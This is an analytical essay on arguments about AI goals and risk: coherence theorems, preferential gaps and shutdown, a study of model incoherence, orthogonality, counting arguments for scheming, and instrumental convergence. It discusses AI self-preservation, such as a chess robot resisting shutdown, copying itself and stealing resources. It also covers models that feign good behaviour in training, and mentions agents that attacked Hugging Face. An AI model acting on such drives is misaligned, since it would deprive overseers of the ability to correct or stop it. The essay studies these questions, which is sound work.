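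An agent can also lose out when nobody is exploiting it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A $1 million liver transplant would save one child, and a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three people. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more people with less money. Once he has made every such improvement, his choices fit a single price per life (leaving aside options too large for his budget), even if he would be horrified to name one.

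### The claim about AI

Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in a 2008 lecture. Omohundro (2009) observes in *AGI-08 Talk* that markets and natural selection only put pressure on irrational behaviour that some competitor is already exploiting. But an AI that can rewrite itself could look for every weakness it might have and remove those that take little enough effort to fix. Taken to the limit, this process would produce the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. In the accompanying paper, Omohundro (2008) predicts that self-improving systems will write their goals down as explicit utility functions and protect them from change.

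Yudkowsky's version is more cautious. He accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but he expects that people couldn't spot whatever incoherence remains in a machine far more intelligent than they are. Similarly, a chess grandmaster makes mistakes, but a beginner can't find them and does best to expect good moves.

Omohundro's prediction requires some process that makes agents more coherent, such as self-correction, competition or training, and that process has to be worth the effort. A theorem about preferences does not show that anything will change an agent's preferences, as *AI prediction case study 5* points out in assessing the prediction. Consider a board of three directors who vote on plans X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. A majority therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards like this run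 successful companies in competitive markets, presumably because rivals can seldom exploit the cycle and the board has better uses for its time than removing it.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection, which Katja Grace (2021) describes and then replies to in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A creature that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it in fact makes after each possible history of the world, and 0 to everything else. We can write a function like this for any behaviour, so we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. This is similar to the empty explanations in section 2, in which an agent was rewarded for doing whatever it did.

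The objection applies to money pumps too. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but we wouldn't say the airline exploited her, because she wanted the trip. The man with the pizza might also enjoy swapping slices. To call his trades a loss, we have to assume that he cares only about which slice and how much money he ends up with. The axioms don't specify what the agent counts as an outcome. If the future were certain, they would require little more than a consistent ranking of the options, and it would be strange if we could infer from that alone that an AI would resist shutdown.

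Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but she doubts that this matters much. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on what happens inside it. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to stay parked, and the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

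Grace gives the example of an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for a membership without morning classes. One can invent a utility function that these choices maximise. But if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. Grace expects such changes to lead to a less wasteful version of the same aims, and only very rarely to something like the twitching creature.

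She argues that the pressure can't be overwhelming, since humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and that it may not apply at all to a system without anything like preferences. She is also unsure whether an incoherent agent should want to become coherent. Whichever of his three preferences the man with the pizza gives up, he will sometimes have to refuse a slice he now prefers.

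Shah is right that we can't predict behaviour from the theorem alone. Grace's argument is about causes, so its strength depends on how developers make a system. Reinforcement learning that scores results, such as whether a program works, penalises an agent that spends its time undoing its own work. We can therefore expect training to make an agent coherent about those results in situations like those in training. It doesn't follow that the agent will weigh everything it cares about on a single scale. A model could be very consistent about making programs pass their tests and still have no settled view about being switched off.

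### Agents that leave some questions open

Elliott Thornley, whose shutdown theorem appeared in section 1, raises a different objection to the coherence argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reviews the results that people cite and finds that none shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid throwing away things it values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern wasteful strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

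The argument that a capable AI must act as if it maximised a utility function has a weak point in its assumption of completeness, which says that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose may still lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once somebody adds a dollar to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps does not maximise expected utility.

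A gap seems to expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose the agent owns the egg and $10, and has a gap between the album and the egg, whether or not the $10 comes with the egg. A dealer offers the album for the egg and the $10. The agent doesn't prefer what it has, so it may agree. The dealer then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may agree again. It now has the egg back but has lost $10.

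The agent's preferences allowed this sequence of trades but did not require it. Thornley suggests that an agent should never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. This agent has turned down the egg with $10, which it prefers to the egg alone, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It doesn't prefer the egg with $10 to the album, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

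The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose that the agent gave up A to reach a choice between B and C, and that it prefers A to B. The rule forbids B, so it has to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, so both B and C would be worse than A. An agent that could foresee this would have kept A.

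A real agent seldom knows every offer in advance. Thornley replies that a loss the agent could not have foreseen is a fault in its knowledge, not in its preferences. The assumption of transitivity is more open to dispute. Ryan Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that agents with incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if they follow any plausible decision theory on which one should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative, a principle that is also attractive. If Doody is right, an agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to meet the conditions of Thornley's proof without giving up something else that seems reasonable.

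Another reply is that nobody has described a powerful and useful AI whose preferences have gaps. This matters less because Thornley is not predicting such systems. He only has to show that competence does not rule them out, and the rule does that if its assumptions hold. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the remaining axioms all assume completeness, so they depend on the same point.

The rule also makes gaps hard to see. Once the agent has given up the egg and $10, it will refuse to swap the album for the egg, as it would if it preferred the album. An observer could tell a gap from a preference only by running the agent again and finding that it sometimes keeps the egg. The difference matters for shutdown because Thornley has proposed training agents to have a gap between being shut down sooner and later, so that they will not give anything up to bring about either. This proposal could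 not work if every capable agent had to have complete preferences.

### Do models become more coherent as they improve?

Researchers can test whether more intelligent entities are more coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now at Anthropic, suggested in a 2023 essay that they tend to be less coherent. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he proposed that the capability an agent applies to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently.

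Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, followed this up by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into a systematic part and a random part. For programming tasks the calculation is simple. Score a run 1 if the program passes a test and 0 if it fails. The total error is the average squared distance from 1. The systematic part, called squared bias, is the squared distance between the average score and 1. The random part, called variance, is how much the runs scatter around their average. The measure that Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence" is the random part divided by the total. These are the results for a single test:

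| Runs that pass | Total error | Systematic part | Random part | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 in 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters. They answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repaired software. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same science question, splitting them at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were noticeably more random. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

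The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions, but stayed as random or became more random on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced the systematic error much faster than the random error, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

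Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that do not serve any stable goal. They expect these failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that the measure is a ratio. A model with a tiny random error and an even tinier systematic one counts as highly incoherent, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. The table shows the same effect. When a model improves from passing half the time to passing nine times in ten, its failures fall to a fifth but its incoherence score rises sharply. Sohl-Dickstein replies that it would be better for a model's errors to be mostly random than mostly systematic, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide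 to superintelligent systems. The use of a ratio also can't explain the difference between long and short answers to the same question, because their accuracy was similar.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiment on reasoning length leaves open whether long reasoning causes incoherence. Splitting the answers at the median removes differences between questions, but a model may also reason for longer in a particular run because it has got lost. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of trouble than a cause of it. The study's own results fit this explanation, since error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget. Combining answers helped much more. Averaging o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32 reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the size of the group,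 though an agent can't use averaging to undo an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

A larger problem is that error-incoherence measures whether an agent gives the same answer to the same question, whereas the axioms of transitivity and completeness concern how its preferences fit together across different choices. A model could guess differently each time at a hard chemistry question and still consistently want to avoid oversight. The tasks also had right answers that the models had every reason to seek, so a misaligned goal had little chance to appear, and RobertM complains that the study more or less assumes away models that hide their aims. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this, and expect that systematic error could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

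A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* found the idea odd because companies are competing to have their models complete ever longer tasks, which requires the models to keep working towards the same goal. The two trends are compatible, since an agent may finish nine day-long projects out of ten and fail the tenth in a different way every time. But the nine successes matter more for predicting what a capable agent can pursue. The models in the study also date from 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a shared goal well enough to carry out an intrusion. Researchers have also tested the axioms more directly by fitting utilities to models' choices, as a later section describes.

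### When the idealisation helps

Economists treat firms as profit maximisers, although they know that no firm fits the description exactly. The assumption works well where wasteful firms lose out to competitors and profit is easy to measure. Assuming that an AI maximises expected utility is useful under similar conditions. The modeller should be able to name the outcomes the agent cares about and identify something, usually training, that made it good at bringing them about. A chess engine meets both conditions, and so does the robot in the off-switch game. For a coding agent, the assumption is a reasonable first guess about how it will try to make its program pass the tests, but it is less reasonable for predicting what the agent will do when someone asks it to stop.

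Showing that a capable AI must have a utility function does not show that the function is about the state of the world in the distant future, though a modeller may assume this without saying so. An agent that gives its highest utility to telling the truth today, or to obeying the next request to shut down, satisfies the axioms equally well. An argument that an AI will hold on to resources or resist being switched off needs a further premise about which outcomes the AI values and how far ahead it looks, and that premise needs evidence from outside the theorem.

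## What do imagined alien minds show?

The axioms of rational choice allow an agent to value almost anything, so modellers have to learn what its goals are in some other way. Since at least Darwin's time, writers have explored the question by imagining minds that want something no human wants. These thought experiments are useful for exposing assumptions that people don't notice they are making, but it is less clear that they help anyone predict a real AI.

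### Strange minds and the assumptions they attack

The pulp magazine covers mentioned in section 1 show a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky, who says the artist probably never asked what a giant bug finds attractive. The artist found the woman attractive, took this to be a fact about her rather than about himself, and so expected the monster to find her attractive too. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the covers never showed men carrying off scantily clad giant bugs, and that an alien in love with a pine tree would have struck everyone as absurd. A giant bug might find the woman as unappealing as the pine tree.

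In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intelligence came close to ours, though not necessarily the same conscience as ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty" to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. His example suggests that intelligent beings could care about right and wrong without agreeing with us about what is right.

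One might still expect any species that builds a civilisation to be kind, since its members have to cooperate. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution could have given these aliens an exact instinct for kinship, so that each knows that one neighbour shares 50% of her ancestry and another only 12.5%. They form alliances with relatives, or with strangers when both sides explicitly understand the terms. They might cooperate very well without any general goodwill, and they would have no reason to extend goodwill to us. (Humans cooperate through looser feelings, whose origin a later section describes.)

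Yudkowsky's 2008 fable about intelligence describes the pebble-sorters, who care above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They accept heaps of 7 and 13 but not heaps of 8 and 15. They can't say why, but a human reader soon notices that the correct sizes are the prime numbers. Some pebble-sorters feel sure that a machine more intelligent than themselves would make correct heaps, since no mind so wise could get something so important wrong. Readers can see that the machine might know all about prime numbers and have no interest in pebbles. They are then meant to ask whether they expect a wise machine to be kind for the same bad reason.

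In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine birdlike aliens who evolved to care about having the right number of stones in their nests. The aliens wonder whether intelligent beings elsewhere would care about it too. As readers, we are in the position of those other beings, and we can tell a correct nest from an incorrect one as well as the aliens can, but we feel no urge to remove a stone. A mind can therefore understand a value perfectly without sharing it.

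All these creatures evolved, or could have. Bostrom uses an example that did not evolve, an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, to challenge the more basic assumption that any mind will have the ordinary wants of a living thing. He asks the reader to picture the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. They seem about as different as two people can be, because we judge how strange a mind is by comparing people with other people. But their brains have the same layers, cell types and chemistry, and they would be close neighbours in the space of all possible minds.

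### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom generalises from cases like the sand-counter to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls it "orthogonal" because he pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent.

He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This definition makes the thesis easier to defend, because the same planning procedure can serve different goals. If a programmer reverses the scoring rule in a chess engine, the engine will search just as deeply for the quickest way to lose. Such an engine is better evidence for the thesis than any story, since people can build it.

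The word "almost" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system may not count as having a goal unless the goal is properly connected to its decision-making, which also takes some processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

The main philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly good and then want it. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, moral knowledge would not be enough to change what an AI wants. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, however. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in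 a richer sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be excellent at planning, and that planning ability matters most for predicting what an AI will do.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, uses biology to argue against the thesis. It calls scenarios such as an AI turning the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence completely from values. In evolved creatures the two develop together, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but it does not refute a claim about what is possible in principle, because an AI need not acquire its intelligence as an animal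 does. The argument is more relevant to what is likely. If the process that makes a system intelligent also shapes what it cares about, some combinations on Bostrom's graph will occur far more often than others.

Bostrom's thesis is consistent with this. He notes that a combination may be logically possible without being easy to build. He also claims in passing that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but that claim needs its own support. He made it in 2012, when it was natural to imagine programmers writing the goal by hand. Writing "count the grains" is certainly easier than writing down everything people care about. Developers of language models write neither, so the comparison does not show what their training will produce.

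*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) rightly concludes from orthogonality only that a very capable system isn't guaranteed to want human welfare, the objective good, or any other particular final goal. Developers therefore shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that its goals are harmless. This is a good reason to test the system, but it provides no estimate of what the tests will find.

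### From possible to probable

Yudkowsky has supported the claim about possibility with arithmetic. If a trillion bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible descriptions. A claim that all minds share some property then has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has the property has that many chances to be true. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, accepts that a very large space can show that strange minds are possible, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to its size when they call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI's preferences will match ours.

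That second use is a counting argument. Vastly more possible goals would be bad for people than good for them. If nothing in training strongly favours the good ones, an AI will probably end up with a bad one. Krakovna and Kramár's argument about shutdown in section 1 had the same form, because they treated every reward function that fits the training as equally likely.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a narrower version of this argument, about whether an AI might scheme, meaning that it behaves well during training only in order to gain power later. Almost any ambitious long-term goal, such as counting sand or proving theorems, could give an AI a reason to scheme, because getting through training with its goal intact would help it pursue the goal afterwards. An AI that behaves well for other reasons needs a much more specific goal. In the strict version of the argument,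 schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible AIs that score highly, so we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers what he calls a hazy version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further account of why training would avoid them. He admits that this is not especially principled, and warns that active selection by the training process could quickly outweigh these counting considerations.

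In February 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parodied the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In a real experiment, researchers had trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 9,999 using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Since there are 19,999 possible sums, the number of ways to answer the other problems while still getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these ways are nonsense. By the logic of counting, the network should fail on new problems, but it learned to add. Larger networks should also do worse on new problems than smaller ones, because they can represent more kinds of nonsense, but they usually do better.

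Networks can represent the nonsense, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by rewarding networks for doing badly on a second set of examples. The resulting networks got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those of the networks that ordinary training finds, so gradient descent avoids bad networks even when they are nearby.

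Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give all outcomes the same probability. The rule works for dice because people make them to be fair. Even with dice, it would fail if we applied it to every angle at which a die might come to rest, since dice almost never settle on a corner.

Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, is one of several people who have tried to rescue the counting argument. He objects that the parody counts functions, meaning complete lists of answers, when it should count the settings of the network's weights. Far more settings produce a simple function, such as addition, than produce any particular list of nonsense, so someone who counts settings will correctly expect the network to add. This is a good reply to the parody, but it makes the original argument harder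 to complete. Although it is easy to see that there are more scheming goals than helpful ones, nobody has shown that more settings of the weights produce schemers than helpful systems.

Another reply, from a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, is that a capable schemer would give the right answers during training whatever its goal was. If so, networks' correct answers to new questions don't show that they have the goals we intended. The commenter adds that this applies only to a system that already understands its situation and can plan around it, and that the small networks in most of these experiments can do neither.

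Carlsmith replies with an analogy. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant last Saturday, and his town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to bet that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that he spent another day playing golf, although there were ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about that day, but it still seems a fair guide to his dinner until we know something about his taste in food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the success of networks at addition doesn't refute counting in general. But he would happily replace the count with evidence about which goals training favours.

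The analogy is less helpful than it looks. A town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many people there eat Chinese food, so the number of restaurants is evidence about what a typical resident likes. But the number of goals a philosopher can describe is not evidence about which goals training tends to produce, so counting them adds little beyond an admission that we do not know.

But Belrose and Pope also claim more than their argument supports. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one bad reason to expect scheming doesn't justify an estimate that low, and their other reasons are brief. One is that scheming needs chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard for the shallow networks they compare modern models to. But models now write out long chains of reasoning. GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training, described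 in section 2, wasn't scheming in Carlsmith's sense, but it shows that a model can produce such chains.

Another commenter on the essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that suggests how to use both sides' insights. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Both goals fitted its training equally well, and it learned the one its designers didn't intend. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. It learned none of the astronomical number of other goals that would still have fitted the training perfectly, so the danger had come from one simple alternative that nobody had ruled out.

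### How the answer depends on what one counts

Another problem with the principle of indifference is that the probabilities it gives depend on how the possible goals are divided up. Suppose an AI has exactly one goal, either to help people or to count the grains of sand on a beach. One modeller gives these two kinds of goal equal probability. A second points out that there are eight beaches, and that counting the sand on each is a different goal. A third agrees, but adds that there are also many ways of helping people. Helpers can differ in whether they put honesty before comfort, or the long term before the short term, and six such yes-or-no choices make 64 kinds of helper.

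| What the modeller counts | Goals that help people | Goals about sand | Chance that the AI helps people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of goal | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One way of helping, eight beaches | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| 64 ways of helping, eight beaches | 64 | 8 | 89% |

The modellers disagree even though they have the same information about the AI. Thought experiments lead people to count like the second modeller, because each new story adds another strange goal to the list, and nobody writes stories to distinguish 64 kinds of helpfulness.

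Dividing the goals as finely as possible doesn't solve the problem. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the point with a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats infinitely many possibilities evenly. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn, and the post argues that we similarly can't say what a "random" AI would want without describing the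 process that produces it.

As a remedy, the philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI had a planning engine with a separate slot for its goal, as the reversible chess engine does, the goal would explain the behaviour, so it might make sense to spread probability over goals rather than behaviours. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's rule, but they also doubt that trained networks have such a slot. A planner that can serve any goal must keep much information and skill that its present goal never requires, and training tends to favour specialised solutions that need less of both.

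They add that even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in any general way. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans and picks the one that another network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considers more and more plans, it will find some that happen to get an extreme rating, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. It will not start blackmailing the hospital's managers to cancel all surgery, because the rating network learned from ordinary hospital plans and blackmail doesn't resemble a safe one. This is a fair warning against assuming that a component has a grand ambition, though the system in the example is much simpler than an agent that works out its own plans over many hours.

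A more popular remedy is to weight goals by simplicity. Suppose we halve a goal's probability for every yes-or-no question needed to specify it. It takes three such questions to single out one of the eight beaches, so the goal of counting sand on any one beach gets an eighth of the probability of "count sand", and all eight together get what "count sand" had before. The probabilities of the 64 kinds of helping likewise add up to the original probability of "help people". This is a clear improvement because listing more versions of a goal no longer makes it more probable.

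The result now depends on how long the descriptions of helping people and counting sand are. "Help people" is short in English, which has words for both, but it would be extremely long in a language that had words only for the positions of atoms. The search for the simplest explanation of behaviour depends on language in the same way, as Section 2 described. Which concepts come easily to a trained network depends on its training, so the weighting can't replace an investigation of that training. One of the commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay also asks what counting the possibilities adds once we have weighted them. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all the possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but the guess that it lands heads about 60% of the time is safe.

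Defenders reply that friendly goals will be a tiny fraction of the space of goals on almost any way of setting it up, unless someone deliberately builds human values into it. The May 2026 post answers with a case from biology. It supposes that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. Yet natural selection produced legs fairly easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces harmlessness as readily, and we can't find out by counting possible goals.

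The author is tempted to conclude that we shouldn't assign probabilities at all when we are this ignorant. A commenter tests this with an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't, settled somewhere safe from the outcome. Almost anyone would take the bet, so they must think survival is at least slightly probable. The author concedes that people's choices imply rough probabilities and that a counting argument provides some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the less the argument reflects how developers train these systems.

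Gyges compares counting arguments about AI with the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. The protein that detects green light would be extremely unlikely to arise from scratch, but it is about 96% similar to the one that detects red, so evolution only had to modify an existing protein. AI developers also start from existing systems and human-produced data. The closest thing to a randomly chosen mind is an untrained network, which outputs noise. Gyges grants that an AI trained only on something like pure mathematics might learn few human-friendly values.

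So an AI system is not a blind draw from all possible minds. But a system that differs only slightly from a well-behaved one can still behave badly. Goldstein and colleagues' bad networks were close neighbours of good ones, and a small change in training would have given the agent in the video game the right goal.

Other critics object to the influence of vivid examples. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people expect AI to have alien or random preferences because they have the paperclip maximiser in mind. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory to support their prediction of alien preferences. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on counting. They hold that human values resulted from a particular evolutionary history that AI doesn't share, which is a causal claim that people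 can check against what is known about evolution and training.

### Is an alien easier to predict than an AI?

Reasoning from how a mind came to exist gives different results for aliens and AIs, although the thought experiments tend to mix the two together. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so Bostrom wouldn't be surprised if it had motives related to food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators and offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake, so it could be less like us than an alien would be.

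Yudkowsky and Soares agree, though they are not very hopeful about aliens either. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They would still think such concern far more probable in an alien society than in an AI trained on artificial challenges and predicting human text. They doubt the aliens because human kindness depended on so many accidents. But those accidents show only one way kindness can arise, in the only technological species we have observed. We can't infer from them how many other ways exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are surely some.

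Soares had estimated odds for the comparison in 2022, in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, an essay that Rob Bensinger expanded and edited. He asked how well things would go in the part of the universe that our descendants could in principle reach, depending on who or what controlled it. In one case, a randomly chosen alien species arrives tomorrow with superintelligent AI that reliably serves it, and the species arranges everything according to its own goals. In another, humans build a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with what we would ideally want. The table converts his odds into percentages.

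| Outcome | Random alien species | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia: at least 95% of the future's potential value | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Weak utopia: less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilisations | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Pretty good: at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 43% | Under 0.5% |
| Conscious "meh": worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 22% | 10% |
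| Unconscious "meh": the same, with little or no conscious experience | 27% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia: worse than an empty universe | 5% | Under 0.5% |
| Strong dystopia: about as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

Soares stresses that he made these numbers up on the spot and that they would probably change if he thought about them longer. His main reason for the gap is that similar processes shaped human and alien values, so aliens' values are more likely than a misaligned AI's to overlap with ours. He suspects that a future run by a misaligned AI would be simple and repetitive, like a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles. Overlap with us has drawbacks too, since humans are proof that an evolved species can be both conscious and sadistic, but he thinks really bad aliens are fairly rare. An alien future can also be pretty good even if the aliens don't care about us,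 as long as their own lives are worth living.

The first column covers a random alien species that has managed to control its own AI, while the second covers only AIs that have already turned out misaligned, so the two don't compare a random alien with a random AI. Someone who thought most AIs would be well aligned could accept every number in the second column. The 90% is also a remarkably confident estimate, because it covers every kind of misalignment, including near misses. An AI that cared about people but gave too little weight to their freedom would count as misaligned, but it would probably not fill the universe with squiggles.

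Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had suggested a way to learn about aliens without guessing. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses his 2018 thought experiment, which is part of an attempt to work out which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. In it, we simulate the Earth on a computer, restarting if necessary, until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation. Shortly before the species reaches our level of technology, we show its members the real world and hand over control. They would soon overtake us because they run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we live. Christiano calls the plan implausible, and he would still prefer an aligned AI. But we could watch the simulated species first and release it only if it seemed kind. In particular, we could test whether its members would hand over control to a civilisation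 that they had simulated themselves.

One critic objected that we know too little about how alien species evolve and how their societies work to predict what they would do in our position. Watching them wouldn't be enough, the critic argued, because we would have to simulate them while they ran simulations and advanced AI of their own, which would take more computing power than we had. We would have to extrapolate from simpler situations, and that requires the understanding of aliens that we lack. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could place the aliens in many different conditions, and could even recruit some of them to explain how their societies make decisions.

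Developers can already do with language models much of what Christiano would need a simulated planet to do with aliens, and they know far more about how a model came to exist than anyone knows about an alien's origins. But the critic's objection still applies to the most important case, a model with real control over the world. Developers can't give a model that control in a test, so they have to infer what it would do with it from how it behaves without it.

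## Which aims can be expected whatever an AI finally values?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Someone who moves to a new city, for example, will almost certainly want a place to live and a bank account, whatever their reason for moving. If the claim is true, modellers can predict part of what a powerful AI system would do without assuming that it wants what people want.

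Steve Omohundro's example is a robot that cares only about playing good chess. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it's off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows this argument easily but that very smart people still dispute it. In his 2008 talk, he predicted that without careful design the robot would also break into other machines to copy itself, and would steal resources, like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The robot could do all this without fearing death or enjoying wealth.

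### The usual list

Bostrom lists five convergent goals, most of which Omohundro had already proposed. He also describes circumstances in which the reasoning behind each one fails.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with many final goals | When the reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy can do the work instead |
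| Keeping its final goals | A future self with different goals would work towards those | Others will cooperate only if the agent adopts a goal they can trust |
| Becoming more intelligent and better informed | Better predictions lead to better choices | Good advice is available, or the improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | The same materials and energy produce more | Learning to use it costs more than it saves |
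| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project | They cost too much to acquire, or rivals already hold them |

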